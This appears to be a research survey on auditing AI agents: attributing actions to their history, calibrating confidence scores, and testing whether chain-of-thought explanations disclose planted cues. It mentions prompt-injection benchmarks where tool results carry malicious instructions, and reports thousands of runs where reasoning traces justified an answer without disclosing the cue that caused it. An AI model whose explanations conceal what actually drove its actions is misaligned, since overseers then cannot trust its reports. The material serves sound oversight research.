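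This reading of the log is sensible and may well be right. But the agent's reply draws on the laptop story, so the story would make its words more probable even if the agent would have recommended the chair anyway. A better test would be to change the report to say that the laptop was a waste of money, rerun the agent, and see whether it still recommends the chair.

The numerical test used only eight runs by Llama 3.1 70B, seven of which Qian and colleagues designed. The correct answers were the sentences that all five annotators had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct 94 percent of the time (a Hit@1 of 0.9375), compared with 81 percent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may come from two items. Requiring all five annotators to agree also tends to keep the sentences that are easiest to spot, and leave-one-out ranked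 one of them in its top three 94 percent of the time. The test covered only sentences inside steps the method had already chosen, so it didn't check whether the gain finds the right step.

### Opposite results from the same runs

Chen and colleagues did check this, on a much larger scale. In each of their 1,351 runs, one action has a single labelled root cause. These actions are steps towards the user's goal (task-aligned actions), harmful steps (often caused by a malicious instruction in a tool result), or refusals. They scored 1,349 of the runs using both the gain, which they call incremental attribution, and leave-one-out applied to whole steps. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

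| Kind of action | Runs | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

In Chen and colleagues' figures, task-aligned actions were the easiest kind to attribute with incremental attribution but the hardest with leave-one-out. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that these actions are consistently the easiest to attribute.

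The airline example suggests why. The labelled cause of a task-aligned action is typically the user's instruction, which comes near the start and gets a large gain because it introduces the task. By the time the agent acts, its own messages and tool calls have repeated most of the instruction, so removing the original makes little difference.

In half of the refusal runs, the labelled cause was the step just before the refusal. Leave-one-out ranked that step first in 95 percent of these runs, and incremental attribution did so in only 18 percent. Both methods give the last step the same score (Chen and colleagues divide one of the scores by the length of the action, which doesn't affect the ranking), so incremental attribution must have given even higher scores to earlier steps. A likely reason is that the first messages establish the subject, which makes almost any later sentence about it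 more probable, including a refusal. When the rest of the conversation is present, removing an early message barely lowers the refusal's probability, so leave-one-out ranks the last step first.

Both methods did worse when other steps came between the labelled cause and the action:

| Kind of action | Incremental: next to the action | Incremental: further back | Leave-one-out: next to the action | Leave-one-out: further back |
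|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 100% | 47% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe | 41% | 30% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 18% | 13% | 95% | 45% |

The two perfect scores mean little, because those runs usually had only a system message and the user's instruction to choose between. The 12 percent score is probably no better than guessing, since the average lengths suggest that runs in that group had about seven candidate steps.

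Yet leave-one-out may have measured dependence correctly in that group. The label marks the step where the action began, but the action may no longer have depended on that step once the agent had restated the instruction. The label and the score can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

For some unsafe actions, the labels also include the steps through which the agent carried out the action. Leave-one-out found more of these steps than incremental attribution in all three sources of runs. Its top three steps included 64 to 90 percent of them, compared with 26 to 66 percent for incremental attribution. This fits the same explanation, since these steps tend to come late and nothing after them repeats what they contributed.

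### Asking about one part of an action

An action can also have several grounds, and a single label per action can't show them all. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. In one example, very similar to the airline case, an agent calls a tool to cancel a reservation, and the right answer depends on whether the auditor asks which policy governed the call or where the reservation number came from.

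Their benchmark has 1,396 such questions about runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and AgentDojo, which tests agents on data containing malicious instructions. The questions concern the policy behind an action, the origin of a value in a tool call, the effects of an earlier failure, and the source of an unsafe action. Each has one labelled source, and most also have a chain of later steps leading to the action.

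Auditors often can't see the weights of the acting model, so Liu and colleagues compute gradients on a small open model, the proxy:

1. Write an alternative action that leaves out the part the auditor asked about. For a reservation number, the alternative is to do something that doesn't commit to that number.
2. Show the proxy the history and ask whether the assistant should take the alternative (A) or the observed action (B). Subtract the logit of the alternative's letter from the logit of the observed action's letter. Swap the letters, repeat, and call the average J.
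3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the embedding of each token in the history, and add up its absolute values.
4. Multiply the result by a factor that is larger for tokens that resemble the words of the question.
5. Add up the token scores in each step and divide by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't win on length alone.

Steps 3 and 4 give token i the score

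w_i = ‖∇J‖₁ × exp(R_i / τ)

where the gradient is taken at that token's embedding, R_i is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words, and τ is a constant. For two of the three proxies, the best τ was 0.1. At that setting, a token whose similarity is 0.2 higher gets e² or about 7.4 times the score, for the same gradient. So a sentence can rank highly because it resembles the question, even if the action depended on it very little. This is useful for finding the relevant part of a long log, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of influence.

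The rankings do change to match the question. Liu and colleagues varied the question on 40 runs while keeping the history and the action fixed. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the labelled source, which is 1 if it always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. It was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague question about the source of the action, and 0.36 with a question about something else. The rankings for that last question scored 0.70 when measured against its own correct source.

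The full system uses three proxies with two to three billion parameters each. If they agree on the top step, that step is the answer, and if they disagree, a slightly larger model chooses from their top three candidates. On 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, the system found the labelled source 64.5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models they tested (though no longer one of the strongest available), found it 60.4 percent of the time when it read the whole log. The results varied a lot by question:

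| Question | Three proxies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy was behind the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

The proxies' overall lead over Sonnet is not very secure. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap: 61 to 68 percent for the proxies and 57 to 64 percent for Sonnet. Reviewers also flagged 17.6 percent of the benchmark's labels because another source was plausible. Without those items, the proxies scored 70.4 percent and Sonnet 67.9 percent, and if each of the four kinds of question counts equally, Sonnet leads by 66.4 to 65.0 percent.

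### What the labels measure

The proxies did worst on questions about where a value came from. In one run, a shop's agent looks up a customer's past orders and finds the ZIP code 77242 in the result at step 12. It uses the code to correct the address on an order at step 17 and to update the customer's account at step 18. When asked where the code in the step 18 call came from, the proxies chose step 17, which counts as an error because the labeled source is step 12. In 73 percent of their errors on such questions, the proxies chose a later mention of the right information.

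Step 12 is the right answer if the auditor wants to know how the code entered the run. But the agent had written the complete address at step 17 and could easily have copied it from there into the final call at step 18. Nobody tested which step the model copied from. An engineer could test this by changing the code only at step 17 and checking which code appears in the final call.

Liu and colleagues also tested runs by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, so they could compare the acting model's gradients with those of other models. Two models from IBM's Granite family, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, were much less likely than Qwen to choose the recorded actions when given the same history, but their gradients ranked the labelled sources higher than Qwen's did. Leave-one-out scores also didn't consistently match the labels better when they came from models that behaved more like the acting model.

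Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a proxy doesn't have to behave like the acting model to be useful. That seems right if the aim is to find the steps a careful reader would pick. But the result also suggests that the labels don't measure what the acting model depended on. The annotators worked from the log, so if two models took the same action after the same history for different reasons, both would get the same label.

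In *AttriBoT*, by contrast, smaller proxies were worse at matching the original model's own leave-one-out scores. A proxy can get better at predicting the labels while getting worse at predicting the effect of removing text from the acting model's context. Another possible explanation for the Granite result is that gradients are a poor measure of dependence for Qwen. Even Qwen's own gradients in this method explain its answer to a multiple-choice question, not the output that produced the original tool call.

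Liu and colleagues write that the chains describe evidence in the visible history and "do not establish causal mechanisms within the acting model", and that they should support human judgement rather than replace it. In the instructions to their models, "causal source" means the step that first introduced the relevant information.

### Failures with nothing to compare

Tan and colleagues apply AttnLRP to the acting model's own computation to investigate why it wrote a wrong token instead of a better one. A piece of text gets a positive score if it favoured the mistake and a negative score if it favoured the alternative.

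The method needs a clear mistake and a clear alternative. Four language models look for the first token that sent the output off course, and people check the cases on which at least two of the models agree. Tan and colleagues then look for an alternative token that would have put the output back on course. They require the wrong token's logit to be at least 1 higher than the alternative's, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability.

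Few agent failures pass these tests. Tan and colleagues got usable pairs from only 51 (17 percent) of 300 failed runs by Qwen3-4B on GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as calendars and messaging. The lack of a suitable alternative token ruled out 68 percent of the failures. On mathematics problems, 41 percent of failures were usable. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and a more capable agent might recover from a corrected token more often. But some failures build up over many steps, and no single token causes them. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or steps in future work.

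The analysts counted a heatmap as informative if they could see in it what had gone wrong, usually that text that should have mattered had too little influence. Most of the maps for the 51 usable GAIA2 cases were informative, so they explained between 9 and 17 percent of the original 300 failures. In one example, a small model wrote a comma after being told not to use any, and the map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative influence on that choice.

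To recognise such a pattern, an analyst must already know which words should matter. On three benchmarks other than GAIA2, two annotators at first agreed on whether and how the maps explained a failure in only 47 to 71 percent of cases. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88 percent of a set of coding failures.

A separate test on 60 failures from all four benchmarks comes closer to measuring which tokens a mistake depended on. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens one by one until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. With AttnLRP, this always worked and took 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 97 percent of cases and 3.7 tokens for plain gradients. This is good evidence that AttnLRP was more efficient than gradients at identifying text that the mistake depended on.

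The absolute numbers are harder to interpret without a comparison with random tokens, which Basu and Chakraborty showed to be important. The test also counts any change in the model's first choice as a fix, even if the new token is also wrong. For an agent, the next step would be to test whether the run then succeeds.

### Scores for behaviour ratings

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can't reliably diagnose failures in agent runs, but they didn't directly test token attribution on agents. They applied word-level attribution only to two simple classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs.

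For the agents, they had GPT-5 read each log and rate six aspects of behaviour, such as whether the agent chose suitable tools and kept track of the state of the task. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from these ratings whether a run on τ-bench's airline tasks had succeeded. The SHAP scores explain that regression's predictions and don't directly show which tokens influenced the agent.

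The ratings themselves help distinguish failed runs from successful ones. GPT-5 found inconsistent tracking of the task's state in 53 percent of failed airline runs and 19 percent of successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this difference of 36 percentage points as a 49 percent reduction in the probability of success, which is a relative figure.

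The sample is small, at 50 runs. The paper reports 28 successes and 22 failures, but the percentages for the ratings fit 31 and 19. The result is also a correlation. Losing track of the state may cause failures, but difficult tasks could also cause both the lost state and the failures. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the SHAP scores are correlative and don't show what caused a particular run to fail. Their argument that people need explanations of whole runs is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show how well token attribution would work on individual decisions within them.

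### Changing a step and running the agent again

It is hard to tell from the log alone which mistake caused a failure. Who&When is a set of failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the decisive error. On its automatically generated cases, GPT-4o was asked to read the log in three different ways and found the exact step 14 to 17 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for random guessing. Liu and colleagues' proxies reached 24 percent. Newer models may do better, but they would still be predicting which step was labeled as the decisive error.

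The alternative is to change a step, let the agent continue from there, and see what happens. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) does this by having the same model regenerate one step with the same settings. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes, and the shift in that distribution measures the step's effect. For example, if a failed run succeeds in 2 of 50 repeats when the agent redoes step 4 and in 30 of 50 when it redoes step 7, then step 7 mattered far more.

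Rerunning the rest of the log can make the wrong step look responsible. If the real mistake was at step 7, redoing step 4 also gives the agent another chance to get step 7 right. Shah uses a special rule to handle this problem, and Shapley values for steps that matter only in combination. He checked the method on synthetic cases where the true cause was known. Known causes are a much better standard for measuring dependence than a reader's label, although synthetic cases may be simpler than real failures.

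*CausalFlow* (2026) starts from a failed run and tries to repair it. A language model writes K small corrections to a step, and the program reruns everything after each one. The step's score is:

CRS(step) = 1 if at least one of the K corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise

This is useful for finding where a repair would work, but it can identify the wrong step as the cause. An agent that sometimes succeeds by luck will sometimes succeed after an irrelevant correction. If each rerun has a 20 percent chance of success whatever the correction, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Comparing the success rate with that of uncorrected reruns would help. A correction can also make a run succeed without removing the original cause of the failure. In the airline example, if a look-up tool returned the wrong purchase time, checking the time against the receipt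 in a later step would prevent the wrong cancellation, but the tool would still be the source of the error.

Redoing the agent's own steps doesn't test the influence of text the agent didn't write. To find out whether the cancellation depended on the purchase time, the engineer has to edit the tool result and let the agent continue. If the edited result shows an old purchase date, the agent might never ask whether to go ahead, and the customer's recorded "yes" would make no sense. The test therefore needs a simulated customer who can respond to whatever the agent says. It also needs a copy of the booking system that engineers can reset, because a reservation can't be cancelled twice.

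If the agent cancels in 18 of 20 reruns with the original date and 16 of 20 with the old one, the difference could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent takes about 200 reruns of each version. Reading the probability of *cancel* directly makes these reruns unnecessary, but only for a single decision with the rest of the history fixed.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attributing a failure to part of an agent's history requires changing that part and rerunning the agent. I think this is right for claims about what a failure depended on. An auditor who only wants to find the relevant policy in a 90-step log doesn't need reruns, and a ranking that agrees with human labels may be enough.

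## What confidence scores measure, and how well calibrated they are

Confidence scores are easier to test than attribution scores, because nobody has a list of true causes to compare attribution scores with. If an agent's log shows a confidence of 0.9 beside a thousand actions, an engineer can count how many were right. But the engineer also needs to know which calculation produced the 0.9, because several quite different calculations produce numbers that look the same.

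### Four ways to get a number

The confidence score that takes the least compute uses the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens as it wrote them. These are usually summarised by their geometric mean, or length-normalised average, which is e raised to the mean log-probability. This needs no extra runs, but the provider has to return token probabilities, and many don't.

When only text is available, one can run the model K times on the same input. If m of the answers agree with the original, the score is m/K. Differently worded versions of the same answer should count as agreement, so a method called semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning and then measures how spread out the groups are:

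H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g)

In the simplest version, p(g) is the share of samples in group g. If the airline's agent is run on the same conversation ten times and cancels seven times, asks another question twice and issues a refund once, H is 0.80. If it cancels all ten times, H is 0, even if every cancellation breaks the policy. The engineer would have to collect the ten tool calls without executing them.

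Someone with access to the network's activations (the numbers it computes inside its layers) can train a small predictor, called a probe, on past outputs that people have marked right or wrong. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

c = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. There is some evidence that the activations contain useful information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined them at the point where a model writes its confidence, and concluded that they contained a signal before any calibration training, and that the training mainly made the stated number follow that signal more closely. The paper supports this with two visualisations of the activations, which are weaker evidence than a probe's measured accuracy on new questions would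 be.

The last option is to ask the model for a percentage N and use c = N/100. This works with any model that can write a number, and it takes a single run. However, the number need not agree with the token probabilities, the repeated samples or a probe.

### Certain wording and uncertain actions

These are invented token probabilities for the airline agent's call to cancel K7Q2MD. In the close case, most of the remaining probability for the function name goes to a refund tool.

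| Part of the tool call | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| Function name (*cancel_reservation*) | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| K7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Q2 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| MD | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Six tokens of brackets, quotation marks and labels | 1.00 each | 1.00 each |
| **Product** | **0.89** | **0.54** |
| **Length-normalised average** | **0.99** | **0.94** |

In the close case, the probability that the agent cancels is near one half, but the average token probability is 0.94. Nine of the ten tokens are copied text or fixed syntax, and their high probabilities outweigh the lower probability of the one token that contains the decision. The product of the probabilities reflects the uncertainty better here, but in a longer output every small choice of wording lowers the product. The probability of the function name is more informative than either the average or the product.

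Now suppose the customer mistypes the last letter and asks to cancel K7Q2MB, which is somebody else's booking. The agent copies the wrong number with a probability of nearly one, because the context makes an exact copy likely. That probability is a fair measure of how predictable the tokens were, but it doesn't measure whether they match the booking she meant. Repeated sampling wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since all ten samples would copy the same wrong number.

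The opposite happens in ordinary prose, where a sentence can have a low probability even though the fact it states is not in doubt. After the cancellation, the agent might write "Your booking is cancelled", "I've cancelled your booking" or a dozen other versions, and none of them may have a probability above 0.1. Grouping samples by meaning does solve this problem.

### Calibration error

Confidence scores are calibrated if, for any score c, a fraction c of the outputs with that score are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that sorts customer-support requests and labels one a billing issue with confidence 0.94. That score is useful only if, over thousands of cases, roughly 94 percent of requests with the same label and score are about billing.

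Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of how far scores are from this ideal. It sorts N outputs into bins by their score and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (number in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here it is for 100 invented actions by the airline's agent:

| Bin | Actions | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Share × gap |
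|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.55 | 12 (0.60) | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 18 (0.60) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 40 (0.80) | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.13. The engineer can reduce it to zero on these 100 actions by replacing the scores in each bin with that bin's observed rate (0.60, 0.60 or 0.80). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists this method, called histogram binning, among the standard recalibration methods, along with Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which adjust all the scores with a fitted formula.

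However, the new scores are no better at telling right actions from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right action has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If all the actions in a bin have the same score, the AUROC in this example is 0.62 both before and after the repair. If the engineer gave all 100 actions a score of 0.70, the overall success rate, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which cancellations to check.

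### What training does to calibration

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which pushes the probability it gives each token towards how often that token comes next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that this calibration should extend to the meaning of whole answers. Among questions where 60 percent of a pretrained model's sampled answers have the same meaning, that answer should be right about 60 percent of the time. The argument holds only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

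Developers then post-train the model, often by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, and there is a simple reason why this can spoil calibration. Say that answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and that the model gives A with probability q. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

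which is highest when q = 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards one, although A is still right only 60 percent of the time.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. It also reports that post-trained models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This applies to an agent rating its own action. Presenting the action as somebody else's might lower the agent's confidence, though a lower score isn't necessarily better calibrated.

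Researchers found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models, and a year later that it tended to be too high, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). For agents, stated confidence seems to have a small advantage at best. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared the two using agents that write code to call their tools, built on models such as GPT-4.1. On factual questions, the ECE was 0.12 for stated confidence and 0.10 for token probabilities at the last step. The figures were 0.45 and 0.42 respectively on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.66 and 0.69 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder. On the last two sets, either score would be badly misleading if taken at face value.

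Models that write long reasoning traces have a similar problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured stated confidence on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning meant to calibrate it. The rate of correct first attempts was 39.1 percent lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* suggests that the calibration of sampled answers may also suffer, because a model can't predict its distribution of answers from the question if it hasn't yet worked them out. These models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much of the miscalibration comes from the reasoning itself.

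Training can improve calibration if the reward depends on it. One such reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.6, for example, the average reward is 0.76 for stating 0.6 and 0.61 for stating 0.99.

### Confidence over a whole run

An agent's confidence in a single step can overstate the chance that the whole run succeeds. If a run has ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and any mistake ruins it, the run succeeds about 60 percent of the time, so a score of 0.95 for the last step would be far too high for the run. Zhang and colleagues call this compounding uncertainty. A wrong tool result can also make a score too high, because it can give the agent good reason to be confident in a wrong action.

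Multiplying confidence scores across steps often underestimates the chance of success, though, because agents can recover from mistakes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found that this makes early confidence a poor guide to the outcome. They had five open models, the largest with a trillion parameters, answer difficult research questions using web search and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, well above measures based on token probabilities. Halfway through the run, neither stated confidence nor any of the token measures exceeded 0.60, and at 90 percent of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

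Agreement among eight complete runs per question, measured by discrete semantic entropy, was also informative. Stated confidence did better on the web-browsing questions, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.92 against 0.80 to 0.84, but semantic entropy did better on HLE for both of the models compared. Semantic entropy takes eight times as much compute, and it can't be used to flag problems midway through a run because it requires finished answers.

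Li and colleagues argue that the early signal is weak because the agent switches search paths. In one run, the agent is looking for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence falls from 70 to 55 percent over four searches as it tries different combinations of clues, then jumps to 85 percent when it finds the right man. The early scores applied to searches that the agent soon abandoned. Across all runs, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last detected switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 by the fifth step after it.

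This explanation is plausible, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent is more likely to have an answer to assess. The comparison can't separate the two effects. Coding tasks give the explanation some independent support, because agents switched direction less often in them and the halfway AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

The confidence was also much too high. Halfway through a run, it averaged 77 percent, but only 31 percent of runs succeeded, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65 percent and the ECE to 0.34. Each ECE equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which happens only when scores are too high across nearly the whole scale.

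Ranking runs by confidence can still be useful. When Li and colleagues flagged every finished run with a final confidence below 90 percent, they caught 76 percent of the failures, and 88 percent of the flagged runs had failed. Restarting such runs, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, worked better than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped. Restarting suits web research, where a failed run has no lasting effects. But it can't undo the damage if an airline's agent cancels the wrong booking, so the airline needs a score it can trust before the agent makes the tool call.

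### How much recalibration repairs

Zhang and colleagues recalibrate a whole run at once. They compute 48 features from the token probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps and how unstable it is within a step. They then train a logistic regression on these features to predict success. A probe uses the same formula, but its inputs are the network's activations rather than features computed from the log.

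On HLE, calibration reduced the ECE from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but raised the AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. A calibrator trained on a multiple-choice test and then applied to HLE ranked the runs just as well, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its ECE was 0.504. So most of the improvement in ECE probably came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds on HLE, which doesn't carry over to other tasks. The ECE of 0.031 is also imprecise. A language model judged which runs had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts 90 to 95 percent of the time, so errors in the labels could easily be larger than 0.031.

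On GPQA, recalibration improved the ranking more, from 0.593 to 0.706. Training on a broad mixture of tasks also improved calibration on new ones. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires planning and tools, a calibrator trained on seven other datasets had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself, but it ranked the runs slightly less well.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains the agent itself by scoring the confidence it states at each step against the final outcome of the run. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. On recorded runs, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from near chance to 0.68 on household tasks, 0.72 on text games and 0.85 on a simulated online shop.

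Part of the improvement on the shop task came from formatting. In one comparison, only 8 percent of the untrained model's outputs contained a readable confidence, and the program counted the rest as 0.5. More importantly, a predictor using only step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence on two of the three tasks. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length, the trained confidence still carried some signal, with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81.

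In live household tasks, training cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. The AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence separated tasks it would probably fail from tasks it would probably complete, but it was much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. An airline might learn from such a score that group bookings go wrong more often than single tickets, but not that a particular cancellation used the wrong date.

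### Does low probability show guessing?

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source browser tool that shows token probabilities to auditors and requires no programming. It colours each token of a response by its probability, from dark green (at least 0.8) through light green, yellow and orange to red (below 0.2). Hovering over a token shows its exact log-probability and the alternative tokens. Lucas and colleagues write that auditors who don't know the mathematics can immediately see when a model is "guessing".

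For the airline's tool call, the colours would be useful when the choice between tools was close. The function name, at 0.55, would be yellow in a row of dark green, and the list of alternatives would show the refund tool. But the call with the mistyped reservation number would be dark green throughout, and harmless variations in the wording of a reply could be orange or red. The list of alternatives helps with these variations, since an auditor can see that "Your" and "I've" lead to the same message.

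Studies of agents suggest that the colours would mean different things for different models. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same web-browsing questions, perplexity at the last step (a measure that rises as the average token probability falls) had an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.58 for Kimi K2.6. Hathidara found that before training, average uncertainty over tokens predicted failure better than stated confidence did. After training, the AUROC of average uncertainty was 0.40 in the text games and 0.43 in the shop. Values below 0.5 mean that token probabilities tended to be more concentrated on steps from failed runs. An auditor who trusted green (high confidence) and worried about red (low confidence) would therefore have done worse than chance.

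Kim and Kang found that the same answer can get a much higher probability after one prompt than after another, so context also changes the colours.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities aren't calibrated across providers and that they haven't yet tested the tool with domain experts or compliance officers. Their tests check whether the tool's other metrics match standard implementations or give stable results, so they don't show that red tokens are wrong more often. Their guide recommends the coloured display for technical experts and other metrics for compliance officers. The colours are probably best used to choose which passages to check first, though green passages may need checking too.

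How often models guess is a separate question, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions updated in October 2026, measures it from the answers alone. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The lowest hallucination rates are 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8 percent, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, out of the 21 percent it didn't get right, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent. These results are still a big change from the benchmark's launch in November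 2025, when all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). However, the questions have changed since then.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that the answers a model gives are more reliable. A hypothetical model might get 20 of 100 questions right, get 6 wrong and decline the other 74. Its hallucination rate would be 6/80, or 7.5 percent, but 6 of its 26 answers, or 23 percent, would be wrong. By the same calculation, ignoring partly right answers, 12 of Fable's 91 answers are wrong, or 13 percent. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. AA-Omniscience removes that incentive by subtracting points for wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether those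 answers would have been red or green in a display like LLM-FACETS.

### Why a calibrated score is not an explanation

A confidence score can be useful even when it uses very little information about the agent. Hathidara's predictor, based on step number and output length, used nothing from the agent's reasoning, the user's request or the tool results, yet it ranked steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones about 80 percent of the time. An engineer could recalibrate it to give a reasonable probability of success for each run, but that probability would contain no information about why the agent chose any of its actions.

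Zhang and colleagues also present their calibrator's weights as a diagnosis of why agents fail. On GPQA, for example, features of the first and last steps had the heaviest weights. These weights show where in the log the signs of failure were, but as with Chaduvula and colleagues' regression, they explain the calibrator's prediction, not the agent's answer.

Well-calibrated scores have the same limit. Suppose the airline agent that subtracts times and the one that only compares dates both make the right decision on 95 percent of bookings. A score of 0.95 on every booking would be calibrated for both agents, so the airline could not use it to tell which one will wrongly refuse to cancel a ticket bought late last night.

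## Written explanations compared with what changed the model's answer

Unlike a confidence score, a written explanation gives reasons for an action. Researchers can test those reasons by adding a cue to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion, confirming that it changes the answer, and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Most of these experiments use the reasoning trace, often called the chain of thought (CoT), as the explanation.

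### Planting a cue

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives a clear version of the procedure. This example uses an invented question: which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon or (D) carbon dioxide?

1. Ask the question without a cue. The model answers B.
2. Pick a wrong answer at random, say C. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is C.
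3. Count the model as influenced only if it changes its answer to C. A change to A doesn't count.
4. Read the new trace. If it argues that argon is stable and so builds up in the air, and never gives the professor as a reason, the model has not disclosed the cue. If it defers to the professor, it has.

The disclosure rate is then:

disclosure rate = influenced answers whose trace discloses the cue / all influenced answers

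Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 498 questions with five kinds of written cue, for a total of 29,880 runs. The model switched to the planted answer in 10,276 runs (34 percent), and its trace disclosed the cue in 7,161 of those (69.7 percent). In the other 3,115, the trace gave reasons for a wrong answer without disclosing the cue that had changed it.

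Some switches happen by chance, which makes step 3 less reliable. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same 198 science questions twice, with no cue either time. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If a cue had pointed to the right answers the second time, those 16 switches would have been attributed to it, and 16 accurate traces would have counted as failures to disclose it.

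The measured disclosure rate can be too low if some answers switch by chance. Suppose 100 answers switch and 60 of their traces disclose the cue, but 20 of the other 40 answers switched by chance. The measured rate is 60 percent, but the rate among answers that the cue changed is 60/80, or 75 percent. Young's design reduces this problem by planting a randomly chosen wrong answer and having the model always pick its most probable token. Replacing the cue with an irrelevant sentence would show how many answers still switch without the cue.

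### Disclosure rates since 2023

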